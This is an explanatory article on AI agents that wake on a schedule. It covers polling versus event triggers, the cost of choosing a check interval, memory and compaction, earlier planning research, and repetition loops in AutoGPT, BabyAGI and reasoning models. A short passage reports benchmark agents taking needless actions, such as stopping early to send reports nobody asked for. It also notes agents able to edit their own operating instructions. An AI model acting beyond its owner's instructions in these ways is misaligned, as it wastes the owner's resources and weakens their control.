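# Autonomous agents that wake on a schedule and choose their own actions: designs and failures

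## How an agent that wakes on a schedule works

A polling agent is a software agent that wakes at intervals, checks its environment and chooses its next action, which may be to do nothing. The environment might be a mailbox, a folder of files, a share price or a chat channel. In 2026 systems, a large language model chooses the action. The central difficulty is deciding how often to stop and check again, a problem planning researchers were already working on in the 1980s.

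A language model takes in text and returns text, and between calls it does nothing. It has no clock and cannot detect that an email has arrived, so an ordinary program, the harness, has to call it. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the harness sends the model the history so far, the model returns the operations to perform (such as reading a page or sending a message), and the harness carries them out, appends the results to the history and calls the model again. Each of these operations is a tool call.

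Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers from November, says these agents spend most of their time asleep. Companies sell them as "always on", which describes the customer's experience. In each stretch of work, which the guide calls a *run*, an event arrives, and the agent completes its task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. A run takes place inside a *session*, the transcript of messages and tool calls. Several runs may share one session, or each may start a new one, and the choice affects cost considerably.

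Letting an agent sleep between tasks saves money on machines as well as on models. In *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, Baeke (2026) describes a small platform he built for personal assistants. They run on small virtual machines that the cloud service suspends and later restores, and each assistant is awake for a few minutes a day. He had rejected two simpler designs. Keeping a machine running for every assistant meant paying around the clock for something that waits 99% of the time. Starting a fresh machine for each request was cheap, but the assistant lost its files and half-finished work. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, documentation from a company that hosts such software, describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Stored data and schedules survive the sleep, but a timer held only in working memory is lost, so the schedule has to be kept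 in storage.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as always-on if records from earlier work shape its next action, whether or not anything runs continuously. A polling agent carries its mistakes and lessons into later tasks, whereas an ordinary agent loses both when it resets after each task.

### One run, step by step

A run begins when a *trigger* fires, which can be a timer, an outside event or a person's message. One kind of timer, a *heartbeat*, wakes the agent at a regular interval with a general instruction to check whether anything needs attention. The other kind, a *cron job*, starts one specific task at a set time or interval, such as writing a summary at seven each morning.

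The harness then assembles the text for the first call from the agent's instructions, the notes from earlier runs and sometimes the transcript of those runs. The heartbeat design spread with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of text files that OpenClaw's harness gives the model on every turn, covering the agent's persona, operating instructions, tools and user.

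Next the model requests tool calls to inspect the environment. Depending on the results, the agent acts, reports to its *owner* (the person who set it up and has the right to instruct it) or does neither. Designers often reserve a fixed reply for the last case, and the harness discards it so that the owner isn't notified. Before the run ends, the agent writes down what the next run will need.

In a hypothetical example, Maria runs a small translation office. She has told her agent to check her mail and calendar every half hour, tell her about anything that needs an answer that day, and ask her before writing to anyone else. Each run starts a fresh session.

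- 09:00:00. The timer fires. The harness loads the instructions and the last note ("08:30: nothing new, still waiting for the printer's quote") and calls the model.
- 09:00:04. The model requests the unread mail. The harness returns a newsletter and a message from a client who wants to move a 14:00 meeting to 11:00.
- 09:00:09. The model requests today's calendar, which shows a call with the accountant at 11:00.
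- 09:00:15. The model requests a message to Maria: the client's new time collides with the accountant, and 15:30 is free.
- 09:00:19. The model writes a note: "09:00: told Maria about the 11:00 clash. Do not raise it again unless the client writes."
- 09:00:22. The model has no further requests, and the harness ends the run.
- 09:30:00. The timer fires again. The harness loads the instructions and the new note. The client's message is still unread and the calendar has not changed. The model returns the "nothing to report" reply, and Maria sees nothing.

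The second run took three model calls (one to request the mail, one to request the calendar, and one to conclude) and correctly sent Maria no message, but only because of the note. Without it, the 09:30 run would have found the same unread message and the same clash, and Maria would have received the same warning every half hour.

### Polling and event triggers

Maria's agent polls, meaning it checks for new activity even if nothing has happened. With an event trigger, the environment calls the agent when something happens. For example, a mail server can notify the harness when a message arrives, often through a webhook, which is a request that one server sends to another's address when an event occurs.

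Every poll costs money. *Good to Go* (2026) counts 1,440 model calls a month for one task that runs every 30 minutes. That assumes one call per run, but Maria's agent would need three even when it found nothing. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), which presents an agent that supervises machine-learning experiments, estimates that a conventional polling design costs $1.60 a day, with $1.44 spent on polling and $0.16 on work. The estimate comes from the developers of a rival design and assumes that every poll uses 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words, the units by which providers bill).

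A flat price is too kind to polling when the runs share a session, because the model has to read the transcript of every earlier look again. Hunt and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Suppose the agent waits a time $T$ for some event and looks once every $p$, which makes $n = T/p$ looks. Each look costs a base amount $c$, plus $h$ for each look already in the history. The total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c+ih)=nc+\frac{h\,n(n+1)}{2},$$

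which grows with the square of $n$. On average the agent notices the event $p/2$ late. Halving the interval therefore halves the delay, doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the second. If something wakes the agent once instead, the cost is two turns, one to set up the wait and one to resume, however long the wait lasts.

Hunt and colleagues tested this in a simulation with one small model and checks every 15 minutes. Over a 24-hour wait, an agent that kept its whole history used about 152,000 tokens, while an agent that saw only the current status used about 11,900. With a plain script that watched the job and called the agent when it ended, the total fell to 212. The three researchers work for a company whose own product is a shared task board that wakes agents. The board needed 923 tokens, and they say the script is better at waiting. The result is easier to believe because it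 counts against their own product, but the task, passing on a six-character code, is very different from reading a mailbox.

Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, tested agents on 100 tasks closer to Maria's case. The tasks used imitation websites, including mail and calendar, and most required the agent to wait for a change and respond. One version of the agent could sleep for a number of seconds it chose before checking again. The other had a waiting tool that compared the page with an earlier copy once a second and had the model judge only whether the new changes met the condition. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the median task cost $1.17 with sleeping and $0.23 with the waiting tool. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the median costs were $4.65 and $0.48, and the sleeping agent completed 56 tasks, compared with 69 for the agent with the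 waiting tool. The sleeping agent reacted faster, in a median of 39 seconds compared with 55. Part of the cost gap comes from poor choices of interval, since agents in the logs slept for five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all.

The waiting tool also polls, and more often than the sleeping agent, but it uses little compute because the model isn't involved in most of the checks. Compute use therefore depends less on whether a system polls than on what does the polling. A simple program can check every second if the model reads only what the program passes on.

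The program may filter out something the model would have recognised. *HiMe* (2026) measured this on data from wearable health sensors. The agent writes a statistical condition, which a program checks continuously, waking the model when the condition is met. This used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens, depending on the model, than running the same analysis on a fixed schedule. The two smallest models found more of the planted anomalies this way (89% against 69% in one case), while the two larger ones found fewer (43% against 57%, and 52% against 58%). With 47 anomalies per model, the smaller of those losses is at most about three anomalies. The comparison also counts only cases in which the trigger fired, which biases it in favour of triggers.

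An agent that polls can catch on the next poll what it missed on the last, but an agent that relies on event triggers may never wake if it misses its only event. In another simulation, Hunt and colleagues had a model match finished jobs to the agents waiting for them. It missed 9 of 250, and each miss would have left an agent waiting indefinitely. Anthropic warns that when event sources call an agent directly, two simultaneous events can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. Event triggers also cover only the events that someone thought to connect.

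### How much the instructions leave open

Some agents work through a fixed checklist of sources to inspect and findings to report. Snowflake, a company that stores and processes business data, gives the example of a recurring job that reviews the previous night's failed tasks, finds the cause of each and summarises what needs fixing. The run ends when the agent finishes the list, and an empty report is an acceptable result.

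A *standing goal*, such as running a shop at a profit, has no end point. The agent must decide what to do in each run, and it can always do more. It stops only because of a *stopping rule*, a condition that someone sets in advance to end a run or cancel future ones. Maria's agent falls between a checklist and a standing goal, because her instructions specify the sources but leave the agent to judge what "needs an answer today".

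An agent can also wake with no goal. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, examined a program named pulse whose heartbeat prompt offers the model exploration, creation, outreach or rest. These four options include no standard for judging when rest is the right choice. An *open-ended task* ("make yourself useful") is close to having no goal, because the agent must decide what would count as doing it.

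### Memory and its failures

The *context window* is the text a language model can take into account in one call. Instructions, notes, tool results and the model's earlier replies all share it, so a session that continues across many runs will eventually fill it. The model's output gets worse before that point. Isabella He's guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, *Context engineering* (2026), cites studies in which models recalled information less accurately as the window filled. An engineering post by Anthropic describes the decline as gradual.

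*Compaction* replaces the older parts of a session with a summary so that the session fits in the model's context window. Anthropic's version starts at 150,000 tokens by default. The summary drops detail by design, and it may not be clear until a later run that a dropped detail mattered.

*Persistent memory* consists of files or records outside the context window that the agent writes in one run and reads in later ones, like the note about the 11:00 clash. In OpenClaw, Shapira and colleagues explain, the harness prompts the agent to save important information before compaction begins. The agents in their study could edit all of their memory files and their own operating instructions. An error in such a file does not go away by itself. Ding and colleagues point out that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence if the agent's search through its notes favours the summary.

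*Goal drift* occurs when an agent gradually departs from the goal its owner gave it, although nobody has changed that goal. Maria's agent would have drifted if, after weeks of summarizing its own summaries, it spent its runs tidying her inbox and ignored urgent messages.

In a *repetition loop*, the agent keeps doing or saying the same thing without making progress. A mild case is the warning Maria would get every half hour if the note went missing.

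A *needless action* is one the agent takes in a run where it should have done nothing. Maldaner and colleagues included 20 tasks in which the awaited event never comes, so the agent succeeds only by continuing to wait. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 19 of them with the waiting tool and 14 with the sleep tool. In the logs, the agent with the sleep tool sometimes stopped early to report, without being asked, that it had found nothing.

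### Who sells them

Several large companies launched always-on agents within a few months in 2026. According to Hunt and colleagues, SpaceXAI released Grok Bot in August and Meta released Muse in September. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user's session ends. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* also counts Google's Gemini Spark among these always-on agents. In October, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet, which watches a user's connected apps, sends a morning brief and asks before it sends messages or makes payments. Anthropic concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Snowflake sells agents for business data that start on a schedule, an event or a webhook. The evidence that Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot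 and Amazon Quick are agents of this kind is weaker, because it comes from ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post.

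## How often to look, and when to change plan: research before language models

A polling agent must decide when to check its environment and when to reconsider a plan it has already begun. Researchers in robotics, planning and control engineering studied both decisions from the mid-1980s to about 2002. Their agents mostly moved around small simulated grids or kept a single number close to zero, so the researchers could measure the exact effect of a missed change or an unnecessary check.

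### Brooks's layered robots

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how most AI researchers thought about mobile robots in the mid-1980s. One system turned sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, a second made a plan from the model, and a third carried out the plan. The problem is delay, because if planning takes a minute, the robot acts on a model of the room that is a minute old.

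Rodney Brooks of MIT rejected the division. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he built the controller from layers that all run at once, each adding what he called a level of competence. His eight levels, from lowest to highest, are avoiding contact with objects, wandering, exploring, building a map, noticing changes, performing tasks, carrying out plans to change the world, and reasoning about how objects behave. A higher layer can override a lower one by suppressing its output, but the lower layer keeps running. If a person steps in front of a robot that is heading for a doorway, the lowest layer can turn it aside at once, whatever the map-making layer is doing.

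An earlier version of the paper (Brooks 1985) showed the system controlling only a detailed simulation. By March 1986 the system had controlled a real robot that wandered around the laboratory. Wandering is one of the lower levels on the list, so this is weak evidence that the same method would work for the planning levels.

Such a robot hardly has to decide when to check, because reading a sensor takes almost no effort and the lowest layer does it all the time. An agent that has to pay for a model call at every check can't copy this directly, but it can divide the work in the same way, as the waiting tool in *SentinelBench* did.

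### The belief-desire-intention loop

Unlike a robot that only reacts, an agent with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design has plans that can go out of date. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the states it would like to bring about, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. Bratman, Israel and Pollack explained the reason for commitment in 1988. An agent with limited computing power can't reconsider every option at every moment, so it settles on a plan and mostly sticks to it.

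The theory of such agents and the software had developed with little contact between them, and Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out to join the two. Their interpreter, the program that runs the agent, loads the initial beliefs and goals and then repeats six steps:

1. Read the queue of recent events and generate options, meaning things the agent could do in response.
2. Deliberate, which means selecting some of those options.
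3. Add the selected options to the agent's intentions.
4. Execute the next action that the intentions call for.
5. Collect new events from outside and add them to the queue.
6. Drop the goals that the agent has achieved and those that have become impossible.

Suppose Maria's agent worked this way. The client's request to move the meeting enters the queue as an event. The agent can tell Maria, draft a reply or do nothing, and it chooses to tell her. It sends her the message, finds no new events and drops the goal of telling her, which it has now achieved. Step 6 serves the same purpose as the note about the 11:00 clash in the language-model version. It depends on each goal having a condition that the program can test, so the agent never drops a standing goal, which has no such condition.

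The interpreter also deliberates on every pass, however little has changed. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), use a version of the loop with a test before deliberation. The agent reads its sensors, updates its beliefs and calls a function named "reconsider". If the function returns true, the agent generates options, chooses among them and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. If it returns false, the agent goes straight to the next step of its current plan.

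An ideal test would return true exactly when deliberation would change the agent's intentions. Finding this out for certain requires deliberating, so the test has to be an estimate, and it saves effort only if it takes much less computation than the deliberation it replaces.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

To compare policies for reconsidering plans, researchers needed a world whose rate of change they could control. In 1990, Pollack and Ringuette introduced the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles while holes appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version in 1991 to compare degrees of commitment, from *bold* agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, to *cautious* agents, which reconsider before every step. They found that an agent's score depended on both how often it reconsidered and how fast the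 world changed.

Schut and Wooldridge ran both kinds of agent again ten years later, on a grid 20 cells wide. Their agent earned points by reaching a hole and always headed for the nearest one. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and lasted 240 to 960 steps. The researchers varied dynamism, the speed of the world relative to the agent, from 1 to 80, and set planning time at 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps, with 25 trials, and they measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score.

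When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious agent did better once dynamism passed about 28. If dynamism is the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent, a hole at that speed lasts roughly 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, and crossing the grid can take 19. A bold agent would then often be walking towards a hole that no longer exists.

The bold agent's lead in slowly changing worlds is harder to explain when planning takes no time, because thinking doesn't delay the cautious agent. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition that it is better to stick to a plan when the world is unlikely to change. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness suffered most because it spent those four steps planning before every move.

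### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

The designer of a bold or cautious agent fixes its policy in advance, which works only if the designer knows how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge built a third, *adaptive* agent that decides for itself when to deliberate. They took the principle from Russell and Wefald, who proposed in 1991 that thinking be treated as one more action with a value. The value of deliberating is the expected improvement in the agent's next action minus the expected loss from the delay. The agent deliberates if this value is positive and otherwise acts.

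In the Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge reduced this to a comparison of distances. The agent reconsiders unless

$$\text{distance to its chosen hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a cell}}{\text{expected number of new holes since it last deliberated}}.$$

Suppose the average distance is ten steps and the agent expects that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The right-hand side is then five. An agent eight steps from its hole reconsiders, because one of the new holes may well be closer, while an agent three steps away carries on. The agent estimates the number of new holes from the elapsed time and the known rate at which holes appear, rather than counting them. The rule therefore works like a timer that runs out sooner when holes appear faster or the agent is farther from its goal.

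When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat the other two at every speed of change in the environment. As planning took longer, its effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's. Schut and Wooldridge still call it the winner because it reached a similar score in far fewer steps. This verdict depends on counting steps against an agent, which their effectiveness measure does not do.

When planning took longer, Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent reconsidered sooner, even though each reconsideration took more time. They explain that the world changes more while the agent is planning, so the plan is older when the agent starts to follow it. The same reasoning applies to any agent that takes minutes to work out what to do.

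The experiment gave the adaptive agent a lot of help. It could see the whole grid, its moves always worked, and the researchers told it the fixed rate at which holes appeared. An agent watching a mailbox has to estimate how often messages arrive, and that rate is different on a Monday morning than on a Sunday.

### Checking more often as a deadline nears

Tileworld agents see the grid at every step without using any resources, and only thinking uses them up. Paul Cohen's group at the University of Massachusetts studied agents that use resources whenever they look. The distinction matters less for a language-model agent, which usually looks and thinks in the same call, since the model that reads the mail also decides how to respond.

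Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, considered a task that may not finish in time. A scheduler that monitors the task can predict a missed deadline early enough to make adjustments, or abandon the task if it can't succeed. Hansen and Cohen used dynamic programming to compute the best decision from the odds of each finishing time, the penalty for continuing and the reward for meeting the deadline. The method starts at the deadline, where the right choice is obvious, and works back to the start, using each choice to determine the one before it.

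A year later, in *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty* (1993), the same two researchers added a penalty for each look to a Markov decision problem, a standard model in which actions lead to new states with certain probabilities and bring rewards or penalties. With this penalty, the best policy may be to take several actions in a row before checking the result.

These methods need a full set of probabilities, but the interval reduction strategy, which Cohen, Atkin and Hansen described in 1994, needs only an estimate of the time left. The agent waits for a fixed fraction of that time, checks, makes a new estimate and waits for the same fraction of what remains. Suppose an agent expects at 09:00 that a job will finish at 17:00, and always waits for half the remaining time. It checks at 13:00, 15:00, 16:00, 16:30, 16:45, and then twice more before 16:57. The seventh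 check is within four minutes of the expected finish. An agent that checked every five minutes would need 96 checks over the same eight hours.

Shrinking intervals also protect against bad estimates. *Genetic Programming to Learn Monitoring Strategy* (Atkin and Cohen, 1993) describes a simulated robot that had to get as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. In the spatial version of the strategy, the robot moves a fixed fraction of the estimated remaining distance before looking again. If its estimate is never more than a third too long, moving half of the estimated distance can't cause a collision, however far away it starts. A fixed stride must be short to be safe near the obstacle, and a short stride wastes looks when the obstacle is far away.

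Atkin and Cohen used genetic programming, which varies a population of programs and keeps the better ones, to see which strategies would emerge for the robot under different conditions. The experiment confirmed some of their hypotheses and left others ambiguous. In a later article, *Monitoring strategies for embedded agents*, they reported finding only a few general strategies, in particular periodic checking and interval reduction, and speculated that there are no more.

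Interval reduction works badly for unexpected events. If the job in the example fails at 13:05, the agent does not find out until 15:00. It suits waiting for something with an expected time, such as a delivery or the end of a computation, but most of what arrives in a mailbox has no expected time.

### Periodic and event-based sampling

Control engineers faced the same choice with machines. A digital controller usually measures a system at equal intervals and corrects it each time. With event-based sampling, the controller instead acts only when the measurement passes a limit. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) calculates the difference between the two methods in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

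The system is a single quantity $x$ that drifts at random. The controller should keep $x$ near zero, and the variance of $x$, the average of $x^2$, measures how badly it fails. Without correction, the variance grows by one unit per unit of time.

The event-based controller waits until $x$ reaches $b$ or $-b$ and then resets it to zero. The average of $x^2$ grows at the same rate as time, so the average wait between resets is $b^2$. The distribution of $x$ is a triangle that peaks at zero and falls to nothing at the limits, which gives a variance of $b^2/6$. This equals $h/6$, where $h$ is the average time between resets.

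The best conventional controller that acts at equal intervals $h$ has a variance of $(3+\sqrt3)h/6$. At the same average rate of correction, the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{V_{\text{periodic}}}{V_{\text{event}}}=3+\sqrt{3}\approx4.7,$$

so the periodic controller has to act 4.7 times as often to do equally well.

Part of this gap arises because the event-based controller resets $x$ instantly, while the conventional one pushes it steadily until the next sample. Åström and Bernhardsson therefore also calculated the result for a periodic controller with instant resets. Its variance is $h/2$, which reduces the ratio to 3, so most of the advantage comes from timing. A periodic controller makes some corrections when $x$ is already close to zero, and leaves large deviations uncorrected until the next sample.

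The comparison counts only corrections, and leaves out the continuous measurement needed to notice when $x$ reaches the limit. Åström and Bernhardsson also considered a more realistic controller that measures $x$ at short intervals and acts only if it has passed the limit. By their formula, measuring a hundred times in the average period between corrections gives a variance only about 5% higher than measuring continuously. Very frequent measurement is therefore almost as good, provided each measurement uses few resources.

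The figure of 4.7 applies only to this system, and there is no reason to expect the same saving from an agent that reads mail. In the other systems Åström and Bernhardsson analysed, the advantage was larger for those that move further and further from zero if left alone, especially with long intervals. Their 2002 paper, *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue sampling for first order stochastic systems*, claims better performance for "some simple systems".

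A practical controller also needs a minimum time between events, because a burst of events could otherwise come faster than it can make corrections. *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* (2008) added such a minimum and found that event-based control could still achieve lower variance than periodic control with fewer corrections.

### The best interval in a simple case

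Often an agent has to poll because nothing will notify it. The best interval then depends on three quantities. Let $c$ be the cost of one check, $\lambda$ (lambda) the average number of events per hour, and $d$ the cost of leaving one event unnoticed for an hour. If the agent checks every $T$ hours, it pays $c/T$ an hour for checks. An event is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks, so it waits $T/2$ hours on average, and the delays cost $\lambda dT/2$ an hour. The total is

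$$C(T)=\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda dT}{2}.$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the slope, $-c/T^2+\lambda d/2$, equals zero, which gives

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda d}}.$$

At this interval the agent spends exactly as much on checks as it loses through delay.

Take a check that costs $0.05, four events a day (one every six hours, so $\lambda=1/6$) and a delay cost of $0.10 an hour. Then $T^*=\sqrt6$, or about 2.4 hours. The daily costs at several intervals are:

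| Interval | Checks | Delay | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $2.40 | $0.10 | $2.50 |
| 1 hour | $1.20 | $0.20 | $1.40 |
| 2.4 hours (best) | $0.49 | $0.49 | $0.98 |
| 6 hours | $0.20 | $1.20 | $1.40 |
| 24 hours | $0.05 | $4.80 | $4.85 |

The heartbeat design that later spread with OpenClaw checks every 30 minutes by default, which costs about two and a half times as much as checking at the best interval. Thirty minutes would be the best interval if an hour's delay cost $2.40, or if a check cost about a fifth of a cent. A reliable trigger that woke the agent once per event, at the same $0.05 each time, would cost $0.20 a day with almost no delay.

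The owner does not need precise figures. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, an estimate of $d$ that is off by a factor of four puts the interval off by a factor of two.

The formula assumes that events arrive at the same average rate day and night, but office mail arrives mostly during working hours. If all four events fell within an eight-hour working day and the agent slept the rest of the time, the best interval would be about 1.4 hours and the daily cost about $0.57. A single interval for the whole day is too long during working hours and too short at night.

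It also assumes that every hour of delay is equally harmful. News of a clash at 11:00 is useful at 09:00 but not at noon, so an owner with deadlines should base the interval on the shortest notice that would still be useful, or have the agent check more often as a known deadline approaches.

The cost of a check may not be constant either. Hunt and colleagues showed that when runs share a session, each check costs more than the last, so the best interval lengthens as the transcript grows. The price of the model call also excludes the harm an agent can do when it wakes and finds nothing to do. If one check in a hundred led to a needless action that cost the owner $5 to fix, the effective cost of a check would double to $0.10, and the best interval would rise to about 3.5 hours.

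Finally, the formula holds only if a check always detects what has happened. If each check detected an event only half the time, the average delay would triple, and the agent would have to check more often to compensate.

Someone also has to estimate $\lambda$ and $d$. The agent's own log can be used to estimate $\lambda$, as long as the future resembles the past, but only the owner can say how much an hour's delay matters, which is $d$. Some agents of 2026 set their own next wake-up, so the model has to estimate both. The sleeping agents in *SentinelBench* set their own wake-ups and often chose intervals that were far too short.

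## The first language-model agents in a loop, and why they repeated themselves

The planning agents of the 1990s chose among options that programmers had written for them. In the spring of 2023, developers put a language model in a loop and let it write its own list of tasks. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the best-known programs of this kind, came out within a week of each other. Both called the model again as soon as they had a result, rather than waiting for a timer. Users soon complained that these agents kept repeating the same work.

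### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the investment fund Untapped Capital, published BabyAGI on 3 April 2023. It was about 100 lines of Python, according to noze's *BabyAGI*, a company blog post, and he wrote it to document the smallest pattern that would work rather than to build a product. The user supplies an objective, and the program repeats three steps, for which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* has three separate prompts:

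1. Carry out the first task on the list.
2. Read the result and add new tasks.
3. Put the list in a new order.

The program also saves each result in a database that it can search by meaning. Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that later tasks use these results as context.

Suppose Maria had asked BabyAGI to find a cheaper printing firm. Its first task might be to list local firms, and the model might use the result to add three more: comparing prices, checking delivery times and finding the best offer. As long as the model adds at least one task for each one it finishes, the list never runs out. Comparing prices and finding the best offer are nearly the same job, so the program may do the same work twice unless the model detects the overlap.

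Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a gaming and software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, the model splits a goal into subtasks and uses the result of each step to choose the next. For Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor read the code and found an initial prompt, a set of permitted actions, a history of messages and a workspace for files and code. On each turn, the model writes its reasoning before it picks an action. Apart from that step, a 2026 harness still uses the same loop within a run.

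People expected a great deal of these programs. Sequoia Capital's article mentions uses from personal assistants to automated sales teams. In Thought Eddies' *Auto-GPT*, one user set up a "Finance-GPT" whose goals included continuously evaluating and adjusting a portfolio. *On AutoGPT*, a commentary from the time, urged readers to extrapolate from the early versions but admitted great uncertainty about how far the approach would go.

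Chatterjee's *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* reports that many developers found AutoGPT unfit for production because it often got stuck in loops and ran for long periods without producing results. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* says agents repeated one task because they could not tell when to step back, and that they also got stuck because they lacked outside feedback. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* says BabyAGI did not solve real problems well either, although it taught thousands of developers the pattern. These are impressions from the press, investors and teachers, and none gives a count.

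AutoGPT had no separate check of whether a task had succeeded, whereas the BDI interpreter had a step for dropping finished and impossible goals. The model that chose AutoGPT's actions also had to determine when to stop, and if it misclassified a finished task as unfinished, it started the task again.

### Two agents that kept track of what they had done

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by GPT-3.5 Turbo. When given a description of a student named Klaus and the current time, and asked what he should do next, the model had him eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 13:00, though each answer was plausible for the time of day.

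To keep characters from repeating themselves, the model plans each character's day, first in five to eight blocks, then in hours, and then in actions of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, the program records what the character perceives and uses the model to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react. If the character reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that moment on. Schut and Wooldridge studied the same kind of test, made before deliberation, in the Tileworld, but here it requires a model call, which takes far more computation than comparing two distances.

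To keep the prompt short, the program includes only the memories that score highest for recency, importance and relevance to the situation. A character may therefore act without a memory it has stored. One character, Tom, recalled that he meant to discuss the election at a party but was not sure there was a party.

Park and colleagues had 100 people rank the characters' interview answers by how believable they were. With observations alone, the answers scored 25.64. Adding plans raised the score to 26.88, and adding reflections, which are general conclusions that the model draws from the memories, raised it to 29.89. Planning therefore made the answers slightly more believable, but that is weak evidence that it made the characters repeat themselves less.

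In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) let an agent choose its own tasks in Minecraft, a game with no set goal. They instructed GPT-4 to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 chose each task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings and health, and on lists of the tasks it had completed and failed. The agent then wrote a program for the task, ran it, read any error messages and revised it. A separate GPT-4 call judged whether the task had succeeded. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, it moved on to another task, though it could return to the first later. This limit mattered because the model sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which the game does not have.

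Wang and colleagues also adapted AutoGPT to Minecraft and compared it with their own agent, Voyager, giving each agent three trials of up to 160 model prompts. Voyager made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 prompts, and AutoGPT after 92. For iron tools, the averages were 21 and 135. Voyager made a diamond tool in one trial, and AutoGPT never did. Three trials are few, and AutoGPT's results varied widely (92 ± 72 prompts for wooden tools). The comparison may also have favored Voyager, because its own developers adapted AutoGPT, which was designed for text tasks.

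Wang and colleagues ran more informative tests by removing one part of Voyager at a time. Without the separate judgement of whether a task had succeeded, the agent found 73% fewer kinds of item. They explain that the agent uses this judgement to decide when to move on and when to try again, the decision AutoGPT users had complained about. When random tasks replaced the model's proposals, the number of kinds fell by 93%.

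### How a loop feeds itself

Each of these agents reads its own earlier output, and repetition in that output makes further repetition more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect. They took 1,000 sentences each from books, from Wikipedia and from a generator of random word sequences, repeated each sentence up to 100 times, and recorded the probability that a language model gave to each token. In their own example, they compared

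$$P(\text{oranges}\mid\text{I love})\quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{oranges}\mid\text{I love oranges. I love}).$$

After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens became more likely. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. Even the random sequences showed the effect, but it was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned high probability, which are the sentences a model tends to write. The model had 750 million parameters, tiny by later standards, and was trained only on Wikipedia, so the size of the effect may be very different in a modern agent.

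If the same holds for tool calls, three identical searches in an agent's transcript make a fourth more likely, which suggests deleting them. But an agent can also repeat itself because its transcript contains too little. If a page fails to load and the next prompt doesn't include the failure, the model has the same information as before and will probably make the same choice. Klaus ate three lunches for this reason. Compaction can have the same effect when the summary leaves out a failed attempt.

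A short note such as "The printer's website failed to load three times, so phone instead" would address both causes, because it records the failure without keeping three copies of the failed request.

### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition has become a problem again in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models 60 problems from a high-school mathematics contest and collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word) is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

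Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion in 37%. A small model trained on a larger model's answers looped in 30% of its own, while the larger model looped in 4%. At temperature zero, the small model looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

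Pipis and colleagues trace the gap between teacher and student to imperfect learning, and prove the point in a simple case. At some stage in a proof, the training texts take the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and go back over old ground with probability $p$. There are $n$ different next steps, each correct in a different situation, and the learner can't tell the situations apart. The best it can do is to give each next step a probability of

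$$\frac{1-p}{n},$$

while going back keeps its full probability $p$. If $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the training texts make progress 70% of the time, but the learner gives each next step only 0.14 and going back 0.3. At temperature zero it goes back, reaches the same point and goes back again.

Models can also repeat an error while making progress. In one answer, a model counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started over. The contradiction stayed in its context, but this did not stop the loop.

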